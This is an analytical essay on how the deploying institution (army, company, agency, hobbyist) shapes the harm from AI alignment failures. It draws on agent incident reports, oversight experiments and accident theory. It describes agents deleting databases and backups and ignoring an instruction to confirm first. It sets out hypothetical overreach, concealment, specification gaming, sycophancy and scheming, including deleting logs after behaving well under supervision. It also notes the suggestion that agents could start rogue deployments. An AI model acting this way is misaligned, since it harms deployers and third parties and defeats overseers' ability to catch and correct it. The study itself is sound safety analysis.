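# How the deploying institution shapes which alignment failures become dangerous

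## What counts as an alignment failure, and who counts as the deployer

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what the people responsible for them intend. Most alignment research examines how developers train models and how those models behave in tests. But the harm from an alignment failure also depends on the deployer, the organization or person that puts the model to use, because the deployer decides what the model can access, who monitors it and whether anyone can undo its actions. Armies, companies, government agencies and private individuals now use much the same models, and they make these decisions very differently.

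Suppose someone asks an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as running code or sending messages as well as answer questions, to tidy a database, and it deletes several thousand records that it has wrongly classed as redundant. At an army logistics office, the records were the only current list of which spare parts are in which depot, and a unit in the field discovers the loss when a delivery doesn't arrive. At a software firm, they were customers' bookings. The customers complain within the hour, and an engineer restores last night's backup. At a benefits agency, they were the proof that certain families qualified for payments. The payments stop, and each family has to prove again that it qualifies, to an office that has lost its file. On a hobbyist's computer, they were old emails and photographs, which may be gone for good, and nobody else ever hears about it.

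The model and the command are the same in all four places. Researchers at a US National Science Foundation workshop agreed that an action that is a nuisance in one setting can be a disaster in another (*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, 2025). A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance.

The army and benefits versions are hypothetical, but the other two have close real counterparts. In April 2026 a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the AI company Anthropic, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software firm that serves rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that the deletion took nine seconds and included the backups. The outage lasted 30 hours. (The account comes from the firm's founder,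 Jer Crane, as Landymore notes in *Claude Deleted a Company's Entire Database*.) The software firm's recovery in the example above therefore assumes that the agent can't reach the backup. The hobbyist's counterpart is Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, who was trying out an agent program called OpenClaw in February 2026 when it began mass-deleting her email. In her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she had told it to "confirm before acting", could not stop it from her phone, and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

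Deployments also differ in who is harmed. In the PocketOS and Yue cases, the deployers harmed themselves, and PocketOS also harmed its customers, whereas a benefits agency's mistakes mostly harm claimants. Safety testing has focused more on harm to outsiders. *Owner-Harm* (Zhang and Jiang, 2026) tested one safety system on two benchmarks. The system flagged all 176 generic criminal scenarios, but only 4 of 27 tasks in which planted instructions turned an agent against its own deployer. The second sample is small and covers only attacks, but the result suggests that a safety filter with a perfect score on generic criminal harm may give the deployer little protection.

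### Telling an alignment failure from other failures

An alignment failure occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, even though it was able to follow them. For example, an agent might delete records it should have kept. If it could not tell apart two people with the same name and deleted one as a duplicate, the cause is incapacity, and a better model would fix it. If it obeyed an official's order to destroy files that an auditor had requested, that is misuse. If a clerk had wrongly marked live accounts as closed, the agent reasoned correctly from bad data. The deletion is an alignment failure only if the agent had evidence that the records were live, or a clear instruction to ask first, and deleted them anyway.

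Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) draw similar distinctions in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, because different risks need different remedies. Misuse calls for measures against a bad user, misalignment for measures against the system itself, and mistakes for ordinary safety engineering such as testing. In their example of a mistake, an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. They count harm as misalignment only if the system "knowingly" causes it against the developer's intent, but they use the word broadly enough to include even a bias that training has made instinctive. They acknowledge that the categories overlap.

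Their definition refers to the developer's intent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a looser definition, in which the relevant intentions can be those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on context. The choice of definition can change whether a case counts as an alignment failure. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. The safeguards were working as the developer intended, but they kept the agency from doing legitimate work. This looks more like a product in the wrong setting than an alignment failure, and the supplier and the agency fixed it by adapting the model's use to the agency's mission. For most purposes "the people responsible" are those who put the system to work within limits that the developer has set.

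Real incidents can be hard to sort. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, Grigorev describes losing the database of his online course platform in February 2026. He had put a second project on the same cloud infrastructure to save perhaps $5–10 a month, against the advice of his agent, Claude Code. He then moved to a new laptop and left behind the file that Terraform, his infrastructure tool, uses to track what exists. Without that file, Terraform began rebuilding everything. Grigorev cancelled the run and told the agent to delete only the duplicates Terraform had already created. The agent began deleting them one by one, then said that a single Terraform "destroy" command would be cleaner, and he let it proceed. By then the agent had unpacked an archive he had given it and swapped in the old file, which described the live platform. The command deleted two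 and a half years of students' work and the automated backups.

Grigorev blames himself, and Fortune (2026) also traces the loss to the setup error on the laptop. Nothing in his account indicates that the agent had recognized that the file described the live platform, so this was mainly a mistake, made in a system that Grigorev had left fragile. Yue's case comes closer to an alignment failure because the agent acted against her explicit instruction. Even there, the chat log does not show whether the agent disregarded the instruction or lost track of it during a long task, which would be a failure of capability.

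The label hardly matters for limiting damage, since the same out-of-reach backup would have saved both of them, but it does matter for deciding what to change afterwards.

### The failure modes

Six patterns cover most of what happens when a capable system departs from its deployer's purposes. The same record-cleaning agent can illustrate all six.

- *Misspecified objective*: the institution sets the wrong target and the system pursues it faithfully. A benefits agency tells the agent to remove every file that no one has opened for two years. It does so, and removes the files of long-term claimants whose cases had simply given nobody any trouble.
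- *Specification gaming*: the system scores well on the measure it was given while defeating the purpose of the measure. A firm rates the agent by how many duplicates its checking program finds at the end of the week. The agent loosens the checking program's settings until it finds none.
- *Sycophancy*: the system tells users or superiors what they want to hear rather than what is true or useful. A colonel who designed the clean-up asks the agent whether the plan is safe. It praises the plan, although it has already found records that have no second copy.
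- *Overreach*: the system takes actions beyond the authority it has, usually to finish a task. The agent has permission to list duplicates and nothing more. It comes across an administrator's password in a settings file and uses it to delete them as well.
- *Concealment*: the system hides or misreports what it did. The agent deletes a table that it should have kept. Its report says that the clean-up is complete and leaves the table out.
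- *Scheming*: the system behaves well while watched in order to pursue a different goal later. Through a month of supervised trials the agent asks before every deletion, because that is the way to win unsupervised access. Once it has the access, it deletes the logs that would show what it does next.

Overreach and concealment often occur together. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, catalogs cases in which agents took steps clearly against a user's intention, and it scores each for overreach and for deception, which is close to concealment as defined above. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases, of which 25 involve both. In 5, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. In none did an agent effectively disable monitoring or erase the logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all of them if it had been applied,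 which is up to the deploying institution. The sample is skewed, though, because 21 of the 44 cases come from Anthropic's own published model reports, and METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. Scheming is especially hard to catalog because a system that behaves well whenever anyone is watching leaves little to record.

A misspecified objective differs from the other failures in the list because the agency's agent did what it was told. The fault lies with the officials who treated "unopened" as if it meant "unneeded", and training the model to follow instructions more closely would not help. Some writers still group it with the other failures. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats misspecification, specification gaming and several related terms as names for a similar underlying mechanism. It counts the Dutch childcare benefits scandal,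 in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, as a case of an AI system with a misaligned goal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that misalignment arises despite good human intentions, so a well-meant but badly chosen target could also count. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate organizational failure from autonomous misalignment because the two need not share causes or safeguards.

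It seems right to distinguish failures by officials from alignment failures, mainly because treating them as the same shifts blame from a public authority to its software. But the boundary is not fixed, because a current language model, unlike a simple scoring program, often has access to the purpose behind its target. It can read the agency's guidance and see that the files belong to people still drawing payments. If it has that evidence and carries out the letter of the order without telling anyone, the officials are still at fault, but the case also begins to look like an alignment failure.

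### Who the deployer is

The deploying institution is the body that puts an AI system to work, sets its task and permissions, and can switch it off. It is similar to the "deployer" in the EU's AI Act, which uses a system under its own authority. The Act distinguishes this from a "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, according to the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The Act's deployer excludes people using AI for personal, non-professional activity, according to the Commission's *Recital 13* page. A hobbyist's agent can also do damage, so the definition here is broader and counts a single person as an institution.

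Setting the task, seeing the actions and stopping them usually go together. In some arrangements they do not.

| Case | Who sets the task | Who can see the actions | Who can stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A contractor's model inside an army's system | The army | The army, but not the model's developer | The army |
| A company's model on test at a state institute | The institute | The institute, as far as the company gives access | The institute can end the test; the company can withdraw the model |
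| A one-person business | The owner | The owner, when watching | The owner |
| A hobbyist renting a company's model | The hobbyist | The hobbyist, when watching; the company in part | The hobbyist; the company can cut off access |

A lawsuit documents the army case. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other firms' platforms since March 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), treats it as undisputed that Anthropic cannot directly see how the military uses the model. A built-in safeguard records risk scores for prompts, but it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. Anthropic's bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare bind only by contract. Axios's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told an appeals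 court it had no "kill switch" once the Pentagon deployed the model, though the Pentagon could test models beforehand.

When the government blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk, its assessment relied on the company keeping backdoor access, a claim the government later backed away from. A district court ruled the blacklisting unlawful in August 2026, but a federal appeals court upheld it in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The facts about access suggest that the army is the deployer. This is uncomfortable because the developer knows the most about how the model tends to fail, yet is the one party that cannot watch it.

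A state institute that tests a company's model is the deployer only of the copy it tests. How much it learns depends on the company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a private exercise, shows the kind of terms that can apply. Four leading developers gave METR their most capable internal models, along with the models' raw written reasoning. They could not veto the report, but each could redact non-public information about itself, or withdraw silently before approving any of that information for release.

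In the one-person business, a single owner holds all the powers but may not use them. Grigorev halted the agent once that evening, when he noticed it creating far too many resources, but about an hour later he watched the destroy command go through. He needed help from outside the business to recover. Staff at Amazon, his cloud provider, found a backup copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

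A hobbyist who rents a model has a supplier with some ability to monitor its use. The commercial version of Claude comes with safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene, so the developer may have a better view of a hobbyist's session than of an army's. But those safeguards are designed to detect abuse, and are unlikely to flag an agent that is emptying its own user's inbox. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and alter, the supplier no longer has this oversight. Yue's run to her computer adds a practical qualification to the definition, because a deployer who can switch a system off only from another room can be too late.

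### The four settings

Armed forces work through a chain of command, often on classified networks that suppliers cannot access, and against opponents who try to deceive them. They use AI for tasks ranging from paperwork to the use of force. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake.

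Companies fall into two groups. A few build and test frontier models, the most capable ones, and run them internally before anyone else has them. These companies can retrain a model that misbehaves. Far more companies sell or use products built on someone else's model. They can change the model's instructions and permissions or switch suppliers, and customers who dislike the result can leave.

Most people who rely on a government agency cannot go elsewhere. Civilian agencies decide on benefits, taxes and permits, and a wrong entry in a file can leave someone without an income. Agencies are commonly required to give reasons for their decisions and hear appeals, but those procedures move far more slowly than software.

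Hobbyists and other individuals run agents on their own machines and accounts, usually with no colleague to check the work. If an agent fails, the loss is mostly theirs unless the agent can send messages, publish or spend money.

These settings differ in their incentives, in how much error they can absorb, and in their oversight capacity, which is the ability to notice a failure and stop it before the harm is irreversible.

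### The claim under examination

The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich gave an early statement of the idea that safety depends on the model and the institution together. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), he wrote, "Every AI system is deployed by a human organization," and concluded that in high-risk uses the people and the system must be reliable as one unit. He took this standard from research on organizations that run hazardous technology with very few serious accidents.

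Dietterich's best illustration is face recognition. Over 15 deployments at public events, the South Wales police caught 234 people with outstanding warrants and had 2,451 false alarms, so about 91% of the alarms were wrong. Dietterich thought a police force could still use such a tool reliably if people checked every alarm and looked for patterns in the errors. But he could not imagine any procedure that would let an officer whose body camera ran the same software handle a false match during an armed confrontation. He advised against using AI in situations where the surrounding organization cannot achieve high reliability.

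Recent incident data tend to support Dietterich's view. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, finds that the dominant patterns of harm involve deployment context, institutional practice, interaction design and misuse. A model can pass every benchmark and still cause severe harm in a school that has not configured it for children's ages. Because the study includes deliberate misuse, it is stronger evidence about AI harm in general than about alignment failures in particular.

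His premise also does not hold for agents that no human organization deployed or is watching, which were a remote possibility in 2018. In its risk report, METR uses "rogue deployments" to mean groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judges that agents inside the leading developers plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments in early 2026, though not to make them highly robust.

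The weak form of Dietterich's claim, that harm depends on both the model and the institution, is hard to dispute. The stronger form, that a good enough institution can make a flawed model safe to use, could be false for some failures. Scheming is the most likely example, because a careful institution relies on observation, which won't reveal the flaws of a system that behaves well only when observed.

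## Incentives, oversight capacity and error tolerance

Whether an institution can use a flawed model safely depends largely on its incentives, oversight capacity and error tolerance. The everyday meanings of these terms are too loose for comparing deployers as different as an army and a hobbyist, so they need more precise definitions.

### Incentives

An institution's incentives are what it actually rewards and punishes, which may differ from what it says it wants. Suppose a benefits agency tells its staff that accuracy comes first but ranks its offices by how many cases they close each week. Checking an AI system's recommendations slows a clerk down and lowers the office's ranking, so even a careful clerk has a reason to approve them unread. If a recommendation is wrong, the claimant finds out weeks later, and the error doesn't affect the ranking.

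Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve its commands one at a time. This was meant as a safety measure, but developers are paid for finished code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. About 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

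*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 12 regular AI users. They reported checking the system's output less when they were in a hurry, when a task seemed unimportant, and when the system had been right several times before. One said that anyone who avoids AI tools falls behind because others use them.

Incentives also depend on who bears the loss. Grigorev lost his own course platform, which gave him a strong reason to change his setup. Officials who wrongly cut off a family's payments still receive their salaries, so they have less incentive to fix the process that caused the error. Courts, appeals and newspapers can make the agency bear some of the loss, but usually late.

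### Oversight capacity

Oversight works only if someone sees the action, understands that it is wrong, has the authority and the practical means to stop it, and has enough time to do so. Yue, for example, saw and understood what her agent was doing but could not stop it from her phone. Small weaknesses also compound. If each of the four conditions holds in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all four hold in only about 66%.

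A user who approves an agent's overall plan cannot catch a mistake in the details of a single command (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reading the finished output misses errors too, and that people need to supervise agents while they work. Seeing an action is often easier than understanding it, so reviewers also need time and evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) makes oversight capacity depend on both. An institution that doubles its agents but keeps the same reviewers has therefore weakened its oversight, even if its rules stay the same.

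An approval rule can exist on paper without constraining an agent in practice. In 2025 Amazon assigned its Kiro agent to fix a bug. The agent was running with an engineer's broad permissions. It changed the live system without getting the approval of two people, as Amazon's rules demanded, and knocked out a cloud service in mainland China for about 13 hours. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cite this among 695 documented incidents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They conclude that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends critically on how an institution configures the agent, as well as on the model. All 12 failure types they identified occurred both when users took part in every step and when the agent worked largely alone. With more autonomy, though, some failures affected people who had never used the agent, and some could not be undone.

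Public reports rarely record approval rules or background activity, so Wang and colleagues could sort the incidents only into low and high autonomy. Their study is good evidence that configuration matters, but it can't show how much.

### Error tolerance

"Error tolerance" has at least two meanings. One is the ability to absorb errors, which comes from backups, spare money, substitutes and slack in the schedule. The other is the willingness to accept errors, which shows in what an institution lets a system do unsupervised. Both also depend on how much time there is before an error becomes irreversible.

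The most dangerous deployers are those willing to risk mistakes but unable to absorb them. A firm that lets an agent edit its database, and keeps tested backups where the agent can't reach them, is both willing and able, and loses only an afternoon to a bad deletion. An army that keeps AI away from weapons because it could not absorb a mistake gives up some speed. An agency that checks every AI-drafted letter three times, though it could easily correct a wrong one, wastes staff time but harms few people. PocketOS and Grigorev, by contrast, both had backups that their agents could delete. Deployers in this position seldom think of themselves as reckless. They can only guess whether they could absorb the kind of failure they fear until someone has tried to restore a backup after one.

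In a government agency, the people willing to accept errors can be different from the people who have to absorb the losses, and it is the latter's ability to absorb them that matters. Officials may decide that a 2% error rate is acceptable, and the agency's budget will easily absorb it, but a family that wrongly loses a month's income may not be able to.

The time available to correct an error before it does serious harm can range from seconds to weeks. PocketOS had nine seconds to stop the deletion. A benefits office that stops a payment by mistake can restore it the next morning with little harm done, but after six weeks the claimant may have lost their home. A weekly review could catch the benefits error in time, but not the deletion.

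Most agent actions seem to leave some room for correction. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that customers' agents took through its programming interface. About 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8%, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified each action separately, so these figures can't capture a reversible mistake that became permanent because nobody noticed it. Restoring a system also doesn't undo effects outside it, a problem that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* lists separately. For example, recovering a table of bookings doesn't bring back the customers who went elsewhere during the outage.

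### A formula for expected harm

A simple formula connects these properties. For a failure mode *m* in an institution *i*, the expected harm over some period is

**H = N × f × (1 − c) × L**

Here *N* is the number of consequential actions the system takes, *f* is the share of them that fail in mode *m*, *c* is the share of those failures that the institution catches in time, and *L* is the average loss from a failure that gets through. All four quantities can differ between institutions, and *f*, *c* and *L* can differ between failure modes within one institution.

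Oversight capacity determines *c*. A longer period before harm becomes irreversible raises *c* because it gives reviewers more chances to catch errors. The ability to absorb errors lowers *L*. Willingness to accept errors tends to raise *N* because the institution hands over more decisions. Incentives can affect every term. Pressure for speed raises *N* and lowers *c*, and a badly chosen target can raise *f*.

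Keeping *f* and *c* separate prevents the common mistake of confusing the AI system's performance with the institution's. In its tests of AI-assisted social science, *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) counts a flawed study as a contained failure rather than a failed output if the lead researcher spots the flaw and refuses to approve publication. The institution worked well in that case despite the AI system's poor performance.

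A setting *amplifies* a failure mode if the expected harm from it is higher there than if the same model did comparable work elsewhere. A setting *catches* a failure if the setting stops it before it does harm, so *c* measures how well the setting catches failures. A fair comparison usually requires dividing *H* by *N*, because otherwise a large institution would seem to amplify every failure simply by handling more work.

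An institution can be good at catching a failure and still amplify it. Suppose an army catches 90% of the instances of some failure and each one it misses does 1,000 units of harm, while a hobbyist catches 10% and each miss does 1 unit. The expected harm per failure is 100 units for the army and 0.9 for the hobbyist.

**Illustrative example 1: where reviewers look.** Suppose an agency's system takes a million actions and 100 of them (one in 10,000) fail. Reviewers check a random 2% of the actions and recognize 80% of the failures they see. On average they see 2 failures and stop 1.6, so about 98 get through. If a triage system instead selects the actions they check, and its selection includes 60 of the 100 failures, they stop 48 and 52 get through.

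When cases are checked at random, training reviewers to catch every failure they see would hardly help, because 98 failures would still fall outside the sample. Better triage catches 46 more failures with the same reviewers, and their workload stays the same if it sends them the same number of cases.

The 80% is also generous. Under random checking, a reviewer would read about 10,000 actions for each failure, and people get worse at spotting things they rarely see. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labeling data missed a larger share of targets when targets were rarer. In one of its studies, where 10% of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets. Combining more people's judgments did not help there, because when each person is likely to miss a target, the majority usually misses it too. So a more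 reliable model can lower *c* as well as *f*, which cancels some of the benefit.

As a second illustrative example, suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of failures. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If the second reviewer instead copies the first reviewer half the time and judges independently otherwise, both miss half of 20% plus half of 4%, or 12%. Three times as many failures get through, although the organization chart shows two reviewers in either case.

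AI reviewers make this problem worse if they share training data. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) argues that human reviewers with different expertise make errors that partly cancel out, whereas models trained on similar data make correlated errors.

### What the formula leaves out

Because *L* is an average, the formula does not distinguish frequent small losses from rare, enormous ones. A system that loses $10,000 a hundred times a year has the same expected annual harm as one with a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $1 billion. A medium-sized company can budget for the small losses but would not survive losing $1 billion. In some military uses, nobody can estimate the average because the worst outcome has never happened.

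The formula also doesn't account for how failures cluster. *N* × *f* gives the same expected number of failures whether they arrive one a day or all on the same afternoon, when reviewers can't keep up. Copies of one model are prone to failing together. *Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (2026) compared pairs of agents that ran on the same model and worked on the same task. About 30% of answers were wrong or missing. If the agents had failed independently, exactly one would have failed in about 42% of pairs, but this happened in only 19%. Shared weights explain only part of the gap, because some tasks are too hard for any model. The copies did not always fail together, so running a second one still provides a weak check.

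The most serious omission concerns concealment and scheming. The formula allows *c* to vary by failure mode, but an institution that measures its *c* on honest mistakes will overestimate how well it catches a system that hides its mistakes. The overestimate is largest where oversight relies on the system's own reports. Even an honest error in a report can mislead. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) describes a participant who believed an agent's log when it listed three items added to a shopping cart, although the browser showed two. Records that the agent cannot edit, such as a bank statement or a separate server log, preserve *c* much better than the agent's own reports do.

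Scheming also distorts estimates of *f*. If an institution estimates *f* from supervised trials, a scheming system will bring the estimate close to zero, which gives the institution a reason to cut reviewers and extend the system's permissions.

### Whether human review works as a check

Many institutions try to raise *c* by having a person approve what the system does. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents that prescribe this. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasize an official's discretion to override the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human input, which none of them defines precisely.

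Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. Police in London judged matches from a live face recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges do override risk scores, but often to detain people the algorithm had recommended for release, and their overrides are harsher when the defendant is Black.

He also thinks the policies themselves cause harm. A rule against "solely" automated decisions gives an agency a reason to add a person who approves everything, since even nominal human involvement technically complies. The agency can then feel justified in adopting a flawed algorithm and blame the junior official who signed off on its decisions. A right to request human review afterwards puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom don't know they have the right or can't afford to use it.

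Most of the evidence for this critique concerns older systems that produce scores and alerts. Newer experiments with AI agents mostly support the claim that reviewers miss a great deal, though the amount they miss varies widely.

For the largest recent test, Anthropic's, a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check its default. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk, so developers working on their own systems might do better.

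The human check would also have added little to the automated one. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, obtained a much better result from people without software backgrounds. The 113 participants supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. Those who wrote standing rules in advance blocked about 20 percentage points less. They mostly chose the rule "ask" and then said yes when the agent asked, personally approving 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead. Participants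 reported feeling in control under every design.

The setup probably explains much of the difference between 13.6% and 59.6%. In Yan's study, more than a third of the requests were improper, the descriptions were in plain language, and the participants' only task was to judge the requests. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among dozens of routine ones while trying to write code. Most real deployments are more like Anthropic's test, because few people would keep using an agent that overreached in a third of its actions.

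Reviewing finished work is also hard. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect the supplied checks did not detect. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Advanced programmers caught 57% and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. An obvious failure seemed to make participants more alert, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a visible one, and 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between, though these groups are small.

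A better display may not make human reviewers much more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Their 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

An AI's answer can make a reviewer less accurate than they would be with no AI at all. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) examine cases of it, including in air defense, in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions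 were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Real products may err less often than this simulated one, but the radiologists were not acting as an independent second check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice also pushed accuracy below the unaided level, although correct advice helped greatly.

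The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work or when they already thought well of AI.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomized trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' cases for specialists, found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who did not. This is evidence against wholesale copying in ordinary practice, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a wrong assessment. Green himself cites a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

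How a review is set up affects how closely people scrutinize an AI's output. Research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (2026) found that people rely less on bad advice if they have to decide before they see the AI's recommendation. Explanations help if they make the answer easy to verify, but can otherwise increase over-reliance. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its individual requests. This suggests that people engage more when asked about the whole approach, though many of the plan rejections may just reflect taste.

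Anthropic found that experienced users let the agent run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users, but interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic interprets this pattern as a sign of active monitoring, and it may be. However, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which is different from stopping something dangerous.

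Green would keep human review but require agencies to justify each high-stakes algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval before using it. An institution would then have to measure *c* in the formula before relying on it. Anthropic's experiment shows one practical way to do this, which is to plant a known failure in the reviewers' ordinary work and count how many of them stop it. The test is cheap enough for a small company to run, but it measures only the failures that someone thought to plant.

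## What research on accidents and reliable organizations supports

Much of the research on unforeseen accidents grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Its cases come from power stations, aircraft, spacecraft and nuclear arsenals. None involves an AI system acting against its deployer's intentions, so they are evidence about how institutions handle a machine's errors, but not about machines that hide their errors.

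### Why Perrow thought some accidents unavoidable

The sociologist Charles Perrow called some accidents "normal", by which he meant that they follow from how a system is built, even if they are rare. The argument in Perrow's *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, has six steps:

1. Every part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures and operators.
2. Designers therefore add alarms, backups and other safeguards against the failures they expect.
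3. If the parts interact in complex ways, two or more small failures can combine in a way that nobody expected. The combination can defeat the safeguards and leave operators unable to tell what is happening.
4. If the system is also tightly coupled, so that each step follows the last with little slack or delay, the trouble spreads before anyone has worked it out.
5. Complex interactions call for local judgment, because only people close to the work can make sense of odd combinations. Tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organization can see the whole system.
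6. No organization can fully have both, so a complex and tightly coupled system will eventually have an accident that its safeguards do not stop.

Four failures occurred at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Together they produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. More than half of the core melted. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some technologies of this kind, shrink others, and redesign the rest so that failures can't spread.

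The sixth step is the least secure. Perrow calls it "difficult, and perhaps impossible" for a system to be centralized and decentralized at once, but he doesn't prove that it is impossible. His theory also doesn't include an estimate of how long an inevitable accident will take to happen. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, relay the objection that inevitability hardly matters if the expected wait is much longer than the life of the system.

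The first serious accident is likely to come sooner when many institutions run similar systems. Suppose some way of using an agent has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a serious accident each year. An institution that uses it for 30 years has about a 3% chance of having one. If 1,000 institutions use it independently, the chance that at least one has an accident in the first year is about 63%.

Perrow did not count the disasters at Chernobyl and Bhopal or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger as normal accidents, because in each case people had made large and avoidable mistakes. He thought simple component failures were far more common than normal accidents, and that these failures persist because of pressure to produce, because investigators are quick to blame operators, and because companies can leave the public to pay for accidents.

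### Where an AI agent falls on Perrow's scales

Perrow rated systems by complexity and coupling. In a complex system, parts share connections and feed back on each other, and operators can learn their condition only indirectly. Almost any deployment of an AI agent fits this description. The agent often reports on its own work, its developers only partly understand how it reaches decisions, and one password may give it access to systems that its owner thinks of as separate, as with PocketOS's backups. Williams and Yampolskiy argue that giving AI components a broader role makes a system harder for its operators to understand, and so leads to more normal accidents.

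Coupling depends much more on the deployer. If an agent drafts benefit letters for a clerk to send the next morning, the agency has hours to notice a mistake, but it has no time if it lets the agent send the letters itself.

Perrow's chart puts nuclear plants and military early warning among the systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Welfare agencies and research firms are complex but loosely coupled, so they can be confused much of the time without having disasters. In a welfare office, for example, cases wait in trays and staff can handle them in almost any order. An agent can change an institution's position on the chart. If it processes the office's entire caseload overnight, the office loses the protection that the delay and flexible order provided.

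Perrow also drew a more hopeful lesson from the year 2000 bug, a flaw in how many computers stored dates. Some systems failed when the year changed, but the failures stayed isolated, and he concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. But institutions had known for years when the problem would occur and had spent heavily on repairs. They would have no such warning of a flaw in a model they all use.

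### The high reliability reply

In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what they called high reliability organizations, which could easily have had disasters but had not. Roberts, in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, recalls that she, Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, soon joined by Karl Weick, started with the US Navy's Nimitz-class aircraft carriers, the national air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Researchers in this tradition also studied electricity grids. *High reliability organizations*, an essay on the theory, quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan's summary of their claim that organizations, "properly designed and managed, can compensate for well-known human frailties".

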